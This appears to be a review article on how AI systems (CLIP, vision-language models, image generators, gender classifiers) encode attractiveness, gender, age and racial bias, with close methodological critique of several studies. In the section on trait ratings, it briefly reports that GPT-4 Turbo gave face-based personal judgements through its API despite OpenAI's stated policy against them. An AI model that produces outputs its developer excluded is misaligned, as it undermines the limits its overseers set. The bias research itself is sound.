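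Konstantin Kiselev, chief technology officer of Youth Laboratories, said that the database behind the contest's wrinkle estimates contained far more white people than Indians, so the algorithm might be biased. Privacy International adds that the software sometimes rejected selfies of dark-skinned people when the light was too dim. Part of the trouble at Beauty.AI was that the data included too few dark-skinned faces for the software to measure them properly, whereas the worry with CelebA is that a program will copy its labellers' taste too closely. Youth Laboratories postponed its next contest and, according to Cosmetics Business' *‘Racist’ result of robot-judged Beauty.AI contest causes uproar*, promised to check the submitted algorithms for discrimination.

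### HireVue drops facial analysis

HireVue, an American company whose customers included Unilever, sold software that scored recorded job interviews by analysing what applicants said, how they said it and how their faces moved. The software was not designed to rate attractiveness, but HireVue built its models partly from data on how well a client's existing employees had performed. If managers had given good-looking employees better reviews, the models could have learned to favour similar faces.

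In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue. In January 2021 the company announced that it had removed facial analysis from its assessments because the analysis added little to what the software could predict from language. The removal did not settle whether applicants' looks had ever affected their scores, and human recruiters could still watch the recordings.

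### What CLIP learned without being told

CLIP was trained on captioned web images, not attractiveness ratings, so any associations it learned between faces and attractiveness had to come from those images and captions. Wolfe and colleagues tested how closely such associations matched human judgments by comparing their 43 CLIP models with ratings of 1,004 artificial faces. At least 30 American raters had judged each face on each of 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness.

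For attractiveness, Wolfe and colleagues ranked the faces by CLIP's score for "attractive" minus its score for "ugly", ranked them again by the average human rating, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the gap between a face's two ranks and *n* is the number of faces. This form of the formula assumes no ties. If both rankings put the faces in the same order, every *d* is zero and ρ is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, ρ is near 0.

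Nine of the models were OpenAI's, five were versions adapted to faces, and another team had trained the remaining 29 on datasets of different sizes. Comparing those 29 made it possible to see the effect of more data. The table gives the average correlation with human ratings for five of the attributes.

| Impression | 80 million image-text pairs | 400 million | 2.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
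| Age | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Agreement on attractiveness rose sharply between the smallest and the middle training collection, then levelled off. A correlation of about 0.5 is well below the 0.90 that Liang and colleagues got by training directly on ratings, but CLIP reached it as a by-product of learning to match pictures with captions. Agreement on trustworthiness, which no one can see in a face, appeared clearly only in models trained on the largest collection. Model size, measured in parameters, made no detectable difference.

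CLIP's similarity to people depended more on how much the human raters agreed with one another than on the amount of data. Across the 34 attributes, the correlation between human agreement and this similarity was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the family of models. Wolfe and colleagues' explanation is that CLIP picks up what a society holds in common, whereas personal tastes differ and largely cancel out. For example, raters had judged whether each face looked like themselves, a question with no shared answer, and CLIP's ranking bore almost no relation to theirs.

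Noise in the human ratings may explain part of this result, because when raters disagree, their average is less reliable and harder for any model to match. But noise can't explain all of it, because the larger collection raised CLIP's agreement with the same human ratings of trustworthiness from almost nothing to 0.36.

A model can rank faces much as people do without showing a halo effect. Wolfe and colleagues came closer to testing for one by examining which impressions go together. The overall pattern was closer to the human one in models trained on more data, but the details differed. Trustworthiness was associated with cuteness in human ratings, but with smartness and happiness in one widely used CLIP model. Because the study compared different faces, it could not show whether attractiveness itself caused any of these links.

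### Changing one feature at a time

To find causes, Hausladen and colleagues used artificial faces that varied in one feature at a time. They scored CLIP on eight scales from psychological theories of how people judge strangers. The scales included warmth, competence and "agency", which roughly means social and economic success.

CLIP's competence scores fell with age for white women and more steeply for Black women, but hardly changed for men. The combination of race and gender also had effects that could not be predicted from either alone. For example, Asian men scored highest on positive agency, on conservative beliefs and on a scale of unfriendly traits such as dishonesty.

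Black women stood out most, with the lowest competence scores of any group when smiling least and the highest when smiling most. Their warmth scores also fell towards middle age and then rose again, while those of white women rose and then fell. A test that used only neutral portraits would not show how much a Black woman's score depends on her smile.

Hausladen and colleagues then repeated the age analysis with two large collections of ordinary photographs, and the distinctive pattern for Black women disappeared. They suggest that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose had hidden it. Alternatively, quirks in the artificial faces may have produced the pattern. The researchers found small differences in brightness between the groups, although the artificial faces gave results similar to real photographs on six standard measures of bias. They tested only one version of CLIP,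 so other versions may behave differently.

The largest differences were between individual faces of the same race and gender. These faces differed in their proportions, among other things, so attractiveness may explain some of the variation. But nobody had rated the faces for attractiveness, so the study doesn't show how much it explains.

### Trait ratings from Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini

By 2024 people could also ask a chatbot how trustworthy someone looked. Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025), in *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro such questions. Newer models have since replaced all three. OpenAI had said it no longer allowed personal judgements from faces, but GPT-4 Turbo gave ratings when the researchers used it through the company's programming interface.

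Gürkan and colleagues wanted to know whether the models' ratings of faces follow the same pattern as people's. In 2008 the psychologists Nikolaas Oosterhof and Alexander Todorov had proposed that people judge faces mainly on two dimensions: valence, roughly how good or well-meaning someone seems, and dominance, how powerful they seem. A later project tested the idea with raters in 11 world regions. Gürkan and colleagues gave the three models that project's instructions and had them rate its 120 faces on 13 traits, including attractiveness, from 1 to 7.

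They analysed the ratings with principal component analysis, which summarises many scores with a few underlying dimensions, called components. The first component is the weighted combination of traits that captures the most variation between faces, and the second captures the most of what remains. A trait's loading is its correlation with a component. To count as a match with the human pattern, the first component needed a loading above 0.7 for trustworthiness and below 0.5 for dominance, and the second needed the reverse.

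All three models passed, with loadings of 0.81 to 0.87 for trustworthiness on the first component and 0.85 to 0.87 for dominance on the second. A stricter test compared the models' loadings for all 13 traits with those for people in each world region. It used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is the cosine between two lists of loadings, the same calculation CLIP uses to compare an image with a phrase. On the first component, the models' loadings were almost identical to people's in every region (0.97 or 0.98). On the second, the coefficients were between 0.65 and 0.79, too low for the loadings to count as similar to those from any region.

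The models thus rated faces as good or bad broadly as people do, but their ratings of dominance differed from human ones once the other traits were taken into account. This result needs some caution, because the published coefficients for Claude and Gemini are identical to two decimal places in every region. Two models from different companies are unlikely to match so exactly, so a copying error seems likely.

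A strong valence component means that favourable ratings tend to rise and fall together, as they did when Thorndike's army officers rated their men. Attractiveness could raise these ratings, but so could a slight smile or the resting shape of someone's mouth. Gürkan and colleagues did not separate these possibilities or report whether the pattern differed between women and men or between racial groups.

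### Benchmarks with generated people

Image generators let researchers test for attractiveness bias without first having people rate thousands of photographs. *VLBiasBench* (2024) was among the first benchmarks to try this on models that answer in text, such as LLaVA and Gemini. It used a library of prompts written for the image generator SDXL to produce many pictures of people who differed in attributes such as race, gender and physical appearance. To test for appearance bias, researchers could request pictures of attractive and unattractive people and compare a model's answers about each. The method is cheap and avoids attaching insulting labels to real faces.

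The weakness of using generated pictures is that the generator determines what an attractive person looks like, and it may also make the attractive people younger, slimmer, better dressed or more cheerful. Generating more pictures won't help, because the same differences will recur in every batch.

Evidence about SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, suggests that the problem is real. Wolfe and colleagues used it to generate pictures of people from prompts with opposite descriptions, then scored the pictures with a program trained on human ratings. The scores separated "attractive" from "ugly" pictures almost perfectly, which shows that the generator followed those prompts. But when the prompts mentioned only race, the white people scored as more attractive than the Black people, and the difference was large. The scoring program could have inherited some of this difference from its mostly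 white raters, but Wolfe and colleagues think the generator was the main source, because many of the links they found in its pictures were absent from the human ratings.

If a generator makes white people more attractive by default, it may also make more white people when asked for attractive ones. A benchmark's measure of bias about looks could then partly reflect bias about race, or one bias could mask the other. Researchers could reduce the problem by checking the generated pictures for age, race and expression and keeping only those that match, or by starting from a single face and altering it. Gulati and colleagues altered single faces when they tested models with a beauty filter.

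## How the joint effects of attractiveness, gender, age and race are measured

Intersectionality is the idea that forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism can combine to cause a harm that neither explains alone. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989. One of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it hired after 1970 all lost their jobs when it laid off its newest workers. The court refused to consider Black women as a group of their own. It rejected the sex discrimination claim because General Motors had employed women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race discrimination claim and advised the women to join another lawsuit against the company.

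Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru applied the idea to AI in *Gender Shades* (2018). They ran three companies' gender-recognition programs on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. IBM's program misclassified about 12% of them overall, but its error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, 12.0% for darker-skinned men, 7.1% for lighter-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. The error rate was higher for darker skin by 27.6 percentage points among women and 11.7 points among men. Separate figures for skin colour and for gender would both have understated the program's error rate for darker-skinned women.

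Researchers can also use beauty filters to test whether making people look more attractive changes a model's judgements of women more than its judgements of men.

### One interaction, two descriptions

Suppose that a beauty filter raises men's average choice score for "professional" from 0.50 to 0.55 and women's from 0.50 to 0.65.

| | Original faces | Filtered faces | Gain from filter |
|---|---|---|---|
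| Women | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Women minus men | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The filter adds 0.10 more for women than for men. The gender gap is also 0.10 wider among filtered faces than among original ones. These two results have to agree because they combine the same four numbers in a different order:

(0.65 − 0.50) − (0.55 − 0.50) = (0.65 − 0.55) − (0.50 − 0.50) = 0.10

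"Looks matter more for women" and "the gender gap is wider among filtered faces" describe the same interaction, so a study that reports both has one finding rather than two.

A model can be unfair even if the interaction is zero. If a model took 0.10 off every woman's score and 0.10 off every Black person's score, Black women would lose 0.20, more than any other group. Crenshaw's concern applies with or without an interaction, since Black women are worse off either way. But removing the two separate biases would solve the problem only if there is no interaction.

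### Gender, age and race biases in the filter study

In their beauty-filter study, Gulati and colleagues put 91 forced-choice questions, or scenarios, to the models. These included 33 pairs of positive and negative traits, such as "confident" and "insecure", as well as pairs of jobs. The researchers first counted how many of the scenarios showed an effect of gender, age or race on the choice scores, pooling original and filtered faces. For each scenario they used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They counted a bias when the p-value was below 0.01.

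Averaged across the models, gender made a significant difference in 76.5% of scenarios, age in 69.2% and race in 62.3%. The table gives each model's percentages, followed by whether the filter changed the strength of each bias.

| Model | Gender bias | Effect of filter | Age bias | Effect of filter | Race bias | Effect of filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 69.2% | stronger | 67.0% | no clear change | 53.8% | no clear change |
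| Phi 3.5 | 78.0% | stronger | 70.3% | no clear change | 67.0% | weaker |
| DeepSeek | 78.0% | stronger | 70.3% | no clear change | 68.1% | no clear change |
| Molmo | 82.4% | stronger | 62.6% | no clear change | 60.4% | weaker |
| Qwen2 | 74.7% | no clear change | 74.7% | no clear change | 71.4% | no clear change |
| Pixtral | 74.7% | no clear change | 75.8% | weaker | 69.2% | weaker |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78.0% | stronger | 63.7% | no clear change | 46.2% | no clear change |

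The percentages can't show which bias is strongest. The gender test used all 924 images in two groups, the race test used 600 in six groups, and the age test used 324 in three. A test with more images per group can detect smaller differences, so gender would probably have had the highest percentage even if all three had equal effects. The tests also treated the two pictures of each person as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

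The results for jobs show the size and direction of the bias more clearly. The scenarios included 19 pairs of jobs, each with one that people associate with men and one they associate with women, such as doctor and nurse. On average, the models' answers differed significantly by gender in 93.2% of these pairs, and every significant difference matched the stereotype. Pixtral chose "aircraft pilot" over "flight attendant" in 77% of its answers about men and 6% of its answers about women. For LLaVA 1.5, the figures were 74% and 25%. Other significant differences were trivial in size, such as Molmo's scores for "chef" over "baker", which rounded to 0.50 for both sexes.

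Another 12 pairs contrasted jobs in which different racial groups are common in the United States, such as bus driver (Black) and aircraft pilot (white). For each pair, Gulati and colleagues compared only the two groups it referred to. The differences were significant in 30 of the 84 tests (35.7%; seven models on 12 pairs each), and 28 of those 30 matched the stereotype. All seven models picked "bus driver" over "aircraft pilot" more often for Black faces than for white ones, by 0.04 to 0.20. Six of them also picked "security guard" over "farmer" significantly more often for Black faces.

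The rate for race is lower partly because the samples were smaller, with only 100 people in each test. But the racial gaps were also smaller than the largest gender gaps. Even in the jobs chosen for their racial associations, gender made a significant difference more often (86.9%) than race did when all six groups were compared (70.2%). Many of these jobs, such as construction worker and manicurist, are also strongly associated with one sex.

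Race had its clearest effect when models had to describe someone as an "immigrant" or a "local", or as "foreign" or a "local". They chose "immigrant" and "foreign" least often for white people and most often for Indian people. The questions didn't mention a country, but the models answered as if white people were the locals. Gulati and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models reflect Western societies. The models were also slightly less likely to call Black people "educated" than people of other races.

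The study did not choose any jobs for their association with an age group. Age made a difference most often in the eight pairs where one job rewards good looks, such as model and makeup artist (85.7%). The AI models may treat youth as part of attractiveness, although these percentages do not show which age group they favoured.

### Did the filter change these biases?

Gulati and colleagues tested whether the filter made gender bias stronger or weaker. In each scenario, they calculated the Kruskal–Wallis statistic for gender once with the original faces and once with the filtered ones, then compared the two sets of statistics across scenarios. They did the same for age and race.

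Gender bias was stronger among the filtered faces in five of the seven models and did not change clearly in Qwen2 or Pixtral. Race bias was weaker in Phi 3.5, Molmo and Pixtral, and age bias was weaker only in Pixtral. No model showed significantly weaker gender bias or significantly stronger race or age bias. The samples for race and age were smaller than those for gender, so finding no clear change in race or age bias is weaker evidence that the bias stayed the same.

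An audit that used only polished profile pictures might therefore find more gender bias and less racial bias than an audit of the same model that used ordinary photographs.

### Whose judgements did the filter affect most?

Gulati and colleagues also measured the filter's effect separately for women and men and found it stronger for women in all seven models (p < 0.001 in each).

The filter changed women more than men in human ratings of attractiveness, apparent age and femininity, so this result doesn't yet show that the models give more weight to women's looks. A model that responded to looks in the same way for both sexes would still have changed its answers about women more. The changes in attractiveness differed by only about 14% between the sexes, so that difference alone may not account for the whole result, but nobody has checked how much it explains.

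The age results, in the study's appendix, are less consistent between models. The filter generally had a stronger effect on judgements of middle-aged people than of old people, and its effect for young people did not differ significantly from its effect for either group. The effect was significantly weaker for Asian and Black faces, and did not differ significantly between those two groups.

A weaker effect could mean that Asian and Black people gain less from looking attractive, that they lose less from looking plain, or that the filter altered their faces less. The result contrasts with the hiring experiment by Kunst, Kirkøen and Mohamdain, in which a filter helped Black women more than any other group. But the managers in that experiment assessed applicants for one job, while Gulati and colleagues averaged the results for Black men and women together across all 91 scenarios, which could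 hide an unusually large effect on Black women.

### What the tests leave out

The interaction in the two-by-two table had a sign, because one gain was subtracted from another. The Kruskal–Wallis statistic has none. If no scores are tied, it is

*H* = 12 / (*N*(*N* + 1)) × Σ *n*ᵍ(*r̄*ᵍ − *r̄*)²

where *N* is the number of images, *n*ᵍ is the number in group *g*, *r̄*ᵍ is that group's average rank and *r̄* is the average rank of all images. (Choice scores have only 13 possible values, so ties are common and software has to correct for them.) Because the differences are squared, *H* is the same whether women score above men or below them.

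Suppose a filter raises women's scores from 0.50 to 0.70 and leaves men's at 0.60. The gender gap changes from 0.10 in men's favour to 0.10 in women's favour, so a comparison of unsigned gaps would find no change in gender bias. Something similar may have happened with Qwen2 and Pixtral, where the filter affected judgements of women more but gender bias did not clearly grow. The method is also unsuitable for testing "beauty is beastly", which predicts that good looks harm women in some jobs, because a harm and a benefit of equal size give the same *H*.

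*H* also depends on how much scores vary within each group. If a model's scores for women are less spread out than its scores for men, the same shift produces a larger *H* for women.

Gulati and colleagues used the Wilcoxon paired rank test to compare two sets of *H* values. The test takes the difference between the two values in each scenario, ranks these differences by size and adds up the ranks separately for increases and decreases. If one total is much larger than the other, the bias was consistently stronger in one condition. The researchers made many such comparisons, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For example, six racial groups form 15 pairs. If those 15 tests are corrected together, an uncorrected p-value must be below about 0.0007 to pass the 0.01 threshold.

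The correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the overlap between scenarios. For example, the list includes both "confident or insecure" and "secure or insecure", and both "calm or agitated" and "calm or raging". All the scenarios used the same people. The 91 scenarios therefore contain less information than 91 independent experiments, and the true p-values are probably larger than the published ones.

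The paper reports tests across all 91 scenarios, but the test for race in DeepSeek must have used far fewer. With 91 differences, the two rank totals must add up to 4,186. The published statistic is 306, which would make the other total 3,880. A split that uneven would be overwhelming evidence of a change, yet the paper reports the result as not significant. Perhaps the test included only the scenarios in which race made a difference to begin with. That would be a reasonable choice, but the results for race would then not describe the whole set.

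These photographs can't be used to study age and race together, because everyone in the three age groups is white and the people of different races are of similar ages. The study therefore can't show how a model judges older Black women, or whether a filter helps older Asian men. It could have compared Black women with Black men, white women and white men, because the collection has 25 people in each combination of race and sex. But the published tests examine gender and race separately, so the question that Crenshaw's plaintiffs raised remains open.

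### Regression as an alternative

A regression can estimate the interaction directly and keep its sign. For one scenario, it could take this form:

score = β₀ + β₁ · filter + β₂ · woman + β₃ · (filter × woman) + person + error

"Filter" is 1 for a filtered face and 0 for an original one, and "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. "Person" is an adjustment for each individual, needed because everyone appears twice. β₀ is the score for men without the filter, β₁ is the filter's effect on men, β₂ is the gender gap without the filter, and β₃ is the interaction, which is the extra effect of the filter on women. In the two-by-two example, β₀ is 0.50, β₁ is 0.05, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 0.10.

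Researchers could fit all the scenarios together and let β₃ vary between them. This would estimate the average interaction, how much it differs between scenarios such as trait questions and job questions, and how uncertain it is given that the same faces recur. They could also replace "filter" with the human attractiveness rating of each picture, which Gulati and colleagues already have. β₃ would then measure how the effect of one point of attractiveness differs between women and men, which would address the objection that the filter changed women more. Researchers could add ratings of femininity and apparent age, but the filter changed these along with attractiveness, so their effects would be hard to separate.

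The result of a regression can depend on the scale, because a choice score cannot go above 1. Suppose a filter raises men's score from 0.50 to 0.60 and women's from 0.80 to 0.88. Men gain more on the ordinary scale (0.10 against 0.08), but women gain more in odds, the chance of one answer divided by the chance of the other. Women's odds rise by more than 80%, and men's by half. A researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report the results on both scales.

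Measuring interactions also requires a lot of data. With groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of the average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes about four times as many people. A study with twenty-five people per group would be big enough to find a large extra effect for Black women, but could easily miss a moderate one.

### Why a filter might widen one gap and narrow others

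Gulati and colleagues suggest that racial bias fell in some models because beauty filters make faces of different races more alike, as earlier studies of social media filters had reported. But the filter did not make it harder for the human raters to tell ethnic groups apart. A model might still respond to a similarity that people don't notice. One could test this by training a simple classifier to identify race from the output of a model's image encoder and checking whether its accuracy drops after filtering.

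Another possible explanation is that scores came close to the top of the scale. When nearly everyone gets the positive answer, groups have less room to differ. Pixtral's average score reached 0.90 on ten of the 33 pairs of positive and negative traits with the filter, and on none without it. Pixtral is also the only model in which both race bias and age bias fell. High scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because they should narrow gender gaps too, and in Phi 3.5 gender bias grew while race bias fell.

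For age, Gulati and colleagues point out that filters make people look younger, and the human ratings partly support this. The filter took the most years off middle-aged people and the fewest off young people, which narrowed the apparent age gap between the young and everyone else. This fits the finding that the filter affected judgements of middle-aged people more than those of old people. By the same reasoning, though, its effect on judgements should also have differed between middle-aged and young people, and it did not. Age bias fell clearly in only one of the seven models, so there may be little general effect to explain.

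The growth in gender bias may simply be due to the filter, which made both women and men look more feminine but changed women more. This widened the difference between the two groups. If the models responded to that wider difference, part of the interaction between attractiveness and gender comes from the filter's different effects on women and men.

### Changing race and gender in real photographs

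The filter study changed how attractive people looked, but it had to compare different people to measure the effects of gender, age and race. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited race and gender instead. They took 48 real photographs of people at work in six occupations, from cook to chief executive. They used a Google image editor to make ten versions of each, a man and a woman from each of five racial groups, with the same clothes, pose, lighting and background. In a check of the 480 edited images, 97.9% showed the intended race and gender.

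In one test, the models saw two versions of the same photograph and were asked who earned more, who was better educated or whom they would feel more comfortable approaching. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the images, and discarded inconsistent answers and refusals, which made up 19.2% of the comparisons. The models tended to pick men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. When asked about income, they picked almost every other group over Black women and often favored white men.

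Forced comparisons like these exaggerate small differences. The pictures are the same apart from the face, so a model with a slight but steady preference will choose the same side nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's income choices were almost completely one-sided in 79% of the 45 possible pairings of groups, which shows that its preference was consistent but doesn't measure the size of the income difference. The last place of Black women also doesn't prove an interaction between gender and race, since separate biases against women and Black people could produce the same result.

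Chen and colleagues also had models recommend a salary after seeing a portrait and a short biography. This is closer to a real decision because the model has relevant information and can give similar people similar amounts. The face still changed the recommendations, but the direction and size of the salary gaps depended on the model and the occupation. Racial gaps were largest for chief executives, and gender gaps were usually smaller than racial ones.

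The form of the question also affected the results. GPT-5 tended to judge the man better educated when it compared two pictures, but it favoured women when it saw one picture at a time and chose an education level from a list. The filter study used only one form of question, and Gulati acknowledges that it varied the order of the options but not the wording. Its findings about gender could therefore differ with another kind of question.

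Keeping the rest of the photograph fixed seems to affect how much gender bias is measured. In multiple-choice questions about salary, Gemini's answers for women and men differed from its overall pattern about twice as much with an earlier set of uncontrolled photographs as with the edited ones. Backgrounds and clothes may have caused some of the apparent gender bias in the earlier set, but the two sets also contained different people and jobs.

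Chen and colleagues did not measure attractiveness. They told the image editor to preserve age and expression, but it might still have made faces more attractive for some groups than for others, as the image generator SDXL-Turbo did for white people. If so, differences in attractiveness could explain part of a racial gap in these results. Human ratings of the 480 faces would show whether this happened. Researchers could also apply a beauty filter to every version, which would let them vary race, gender and attractiveness on the same underlying photograph.

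### Separating the paths from gender to a score

An applicant's gender can affect a résumé score through any average difference in qualifications between women and men, through the applicant's first name, and through a photograph. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,884 artificial résumés to separate these effects. They used American population statistics to give the applicants realistic combinations of age, race, gender, education, experience, name and state of residence. Models then scored each applicant from 0 to 100 for one of five occupations.

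The total effect of gender is the difference between the average scores that applicants would get if all were men and if all were women. It has two parts:

direct effect = *E*[score as a man, with a woman's résumé details] − *E*[score as a woman]

indirect effect = *E*[score as a man] − *E*[score as a man, with a woman's résumé details]

*E* means the average, and "résumé details" are the education, experience, name and address that the applicant would have had as a woman. If women and men both average 70 points, and men with women's résumé details would average 73, the direct effect is +3 and the indirect effect is −3. These cancel out, so the total effect is zero even though gender affects the score in two ways. Yu and colleagues found this in 6 of 120 results, which covered race as well as gender.

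They split the indirect effect further, into one part that passes through qualifications and another that passes through names and addresses. This follows American discrimination law, under which an employer may be able to defend a gap that comes from job-related qualifications, but not one that comes from proxies for race or sex.

To test the effect of photographs, the researchers compared results for images of the same résumés with and without an artificial headshot. Adding the headshot noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons, so the models evidently used something in the picture in those cases.

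Without a photograph, a model sees only the résumé, so gender can affect the score only through what the résumé contains. If the analysis had captured all of that content, the direct effect would have been zero, but Yu and colleagues found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 results without photographs. They conclude that the models inferred race or gender from details such as names, but by their own definitions an influence through names is indirect. The analysis also merged some detailed categories into broader ones, so the reported direct effects probably include influences that were measured too coarsely.

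With a photograph, the direct effect includes everything in the picture that differs between the groups. Yu and colleagues gave the image generator only age, race and gender, plus instructions for a formal portrait, and they acknowledge that hairstyles, glasses and other features of the headshots may have varied too. If the generator made women more attractive than men, a response to attractiveness would count as a direct effect of gender. With attractiveness ratings for the headshots, researchers could treat attractiveness as a separate path from gender to the score.

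## Attractiveness in image generators and gender classifiers

The headshots in the résumé experiment by Yu and colleagues came from image generators, which are also used to make pictures of people for advertisements and websites. If a generator makes "trustworthy" people more attractive, or makes people of one race more attractive than people of another, its pictures carry that bias wherever people use them.

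Researchers can test for the link between looks and character by reversing the usual experiment. They ask an image generator for an "intelligent" person and check how closely the face resembles the faces it produces for an "attractive" person.

### Asking for an "intelligent" person

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, ran this test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used open generator from 2022. A typical prompt was "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". The prompts varied the person's gender (woman or man), race (Asian, Black or white) and a descriptive word (attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable, happy or the opposite of one of these), which neutral prompts left out. They generated 200 pictures for each of the 66 combinations, or 13,200 faces in total.

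CLIP then converted each picture into 512 numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over the 200 pictures in each combination and measured how far apart the averages were. For Asian and Black women, faces made with positive words were closer to "attractive" and those made with negative words were closer to "unattractive". The pattern was weaker for men, though fairly clear for Asian men. The results for White women were less consistent, and some faces made with positive words were closer to "unattractive".

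Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, added 13,200 faces from a newer version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and cropped all the pictures to remove clothes and backgrounds. This time they compared individual faces instead of averages. For each word and group they calculated

*L* = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

so a positive *L* means that the faces are closer to "attractive". They also repeated the analysis with ArcFace, a network built for face recognition, in case CLIP had added its own associations between looks and character.

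In both versions of Stable Diffusion and with both networks, *L* was positive for positive words and negative for negative words. Every result was statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men. The tests overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat the 40,000 distances behind each average as independent when they come from just 400 pictures. But the same pattern across so many words and groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

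The groups with the strongest link differed between versions. Doh and colleagues compared how strongly faces generated as "attractive" correlated with faces generated from positive words and with faces generated from negative words. In version 2.1, measured with CLIP, the difference was 0.084 for Asian women, 0.053 for Black women and 0.013 for white women. In version 3.5, it was between 0.051 and 0.061 for all three groups of women, and white men had the highest figure of any group (0.065). The paper concludes that the bias falls most heavily on Black and Asian women, which fits the results for version 2.1 better than those for version 3.5.

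Part of the resemblance may come from the wording. All five negative words begin with "un-", so "unintelligent" and "unattractive" faces might look alike because the generator reacts to a generally negative prompt. Using "stupid" and "plain" instead would help to check this. "Happy" is a special case because a smile is visible and can itself make a face more attractive. The studies show that the generator draws "intelligent" and "attractive" people alike, but since nobody rated these pictures for attractiveness, it is unknown whether people would find the "intelligent" ones good-looking.

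### What the generator draws by default

With neutral prompts, which had no descriptive word, version 2.1 generally produced faces closer to "unattractive". In version 3.5, measured with CLIP, women's faces from neutral prompts were closer to "attractive" and men's were closer to "unattractive".

This result needs more caution than the comparison of positive and negative words. The average distance between two sets of faces depends on how varied each set is, not only on how far apart they are. If a generator makes "attractive" women nearly identical and "unattractive" women very different from one another, almost any face will be closer on average to the "attractive" set. That can't explain why "intelligent" and "unintelligent" faces are closer to opposite sets, but it could make neutral faces closer to the "attractive" one.

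Version 3.5 also made people look younger than version 2.1 did. In both versions, positive words tended to produce younger faces than negative ones, according to age-estimation software. Version 3.5 often showed unhappy women as older, less groomed and without make-up, whereas version 2.1 showed unhappiness mostly through facial expression.

Other generators also tend to produce pictures of young people. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, made 5,984 pictures from prompts about features such as hair, eyes and skin, and asked social media users who were women or non-binary to rate 1,200 of them. They report that 74% of the people pictured looked young and 86.5% had lighter skin. Prompts with unflattering features, such as a wide nose, also produced more sexualised pictures.

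### Gender classifiers make more errors on some women

Both Doh studies also tested gender classifiers, the kind of program Buolamwini and Gebru had audited. They ran InsightFace, DeepFace and FairFace on the generated faces and counted an answer as correct if it matched the gender in the prompt.

Negative words made errors on women's faces far more common. With faces from version 2.1, InsightFace mislabelled 15% of "happy" women and 72% of "unhappy" ones, and DeepFace mislabelled 31% and 89%. For "intelligent" and "unintelligent" women, the error rates were 24% and 67% with InsightFace and 36% and 82% with DeepFace. FairFace mislabelled only 9% of "unhappy" women.

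Black women fared worst. InsightFace mislabelled 90.5% of the images of "unhappy" Black women generated by version 2.1 and 99% of those generated by version 3.5. For "unattractive" Black women, its error rate rose from 47% to 90%. Doh and colleagues report that errors also rose clearly for Asian women, though by less, and that the pattern for white women was more mixed.

Errors were common even with neutral prompts. The table shows the percentage of faces each classifier mislabelled, first for version 2.1 and then for version 3.5.

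| Group | InsightFace | DeepFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 10.0 / 2.0 | 39.0 / 22.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Black women | 60.5 / 41.5 | 67.5 / 41.5 | 4.5 / 0.5 |
| White women | 43.0 / 7.5 | 44.0 / 6.5 | 5.0 / 0 |
| Asian men | 14.0 / 10.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Black men | 10.0 / 3.0 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| White men | 10.5 / 17.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

These figures imply that InsightFace labelled about 62% of the neutral women from version 2.1 correctly, although the paper's text gives 80.9%. In the table, InsightFace also made fewer errors on Asian women than on white women, so it would be misleading to treat non-white women as one group.

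DeepFace classified nearly all the men correctly, but it also classified most of the women generated with some negative words as men. Its accuracy on men is therefore less impressive than it seems, because a program that always answered "man" would also get every man right.

For every negative word, FairFace correctly labelled at least 88.7% of the women from version 3.5, while making almost no errors on men. Most of these pictures must therefore have contained enough information to identify a woman, and the other two classifiers failed to use it. No human checked the faces, so the generator may still have caused some errors by drawing a man when the prompt asked for an unhappy woman.

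The most likely explanation is that these classifiers rely on make-up, youth or a smile to recognise women. Doh and colleagues cite earlier evidence that gender classifiers depend heavily on cosmetics around the eyes and lips. The results for men also fit this explanation, because InsightFace was more accurate on men's faces generated with negative words than on those generated with positive ones. The studies did not vary make-up, age and expression separately, so they can't show which matters most, or how much of the error is due to attractiveness itself.

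### Faces from prompts that never mention looks

Most people who ask an image generator for a doctor or a shop worker don't mention looks. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested what faces generators produce from such prompts. They gave 27 generators prompts that combined one of 14 racial or national labels, a sex and one of eight occupations, such as "Nigerian female lawyer". They asked for five pictures of each combination, added prompts that left out one of the three terms, and collected 51,300 faces in total.

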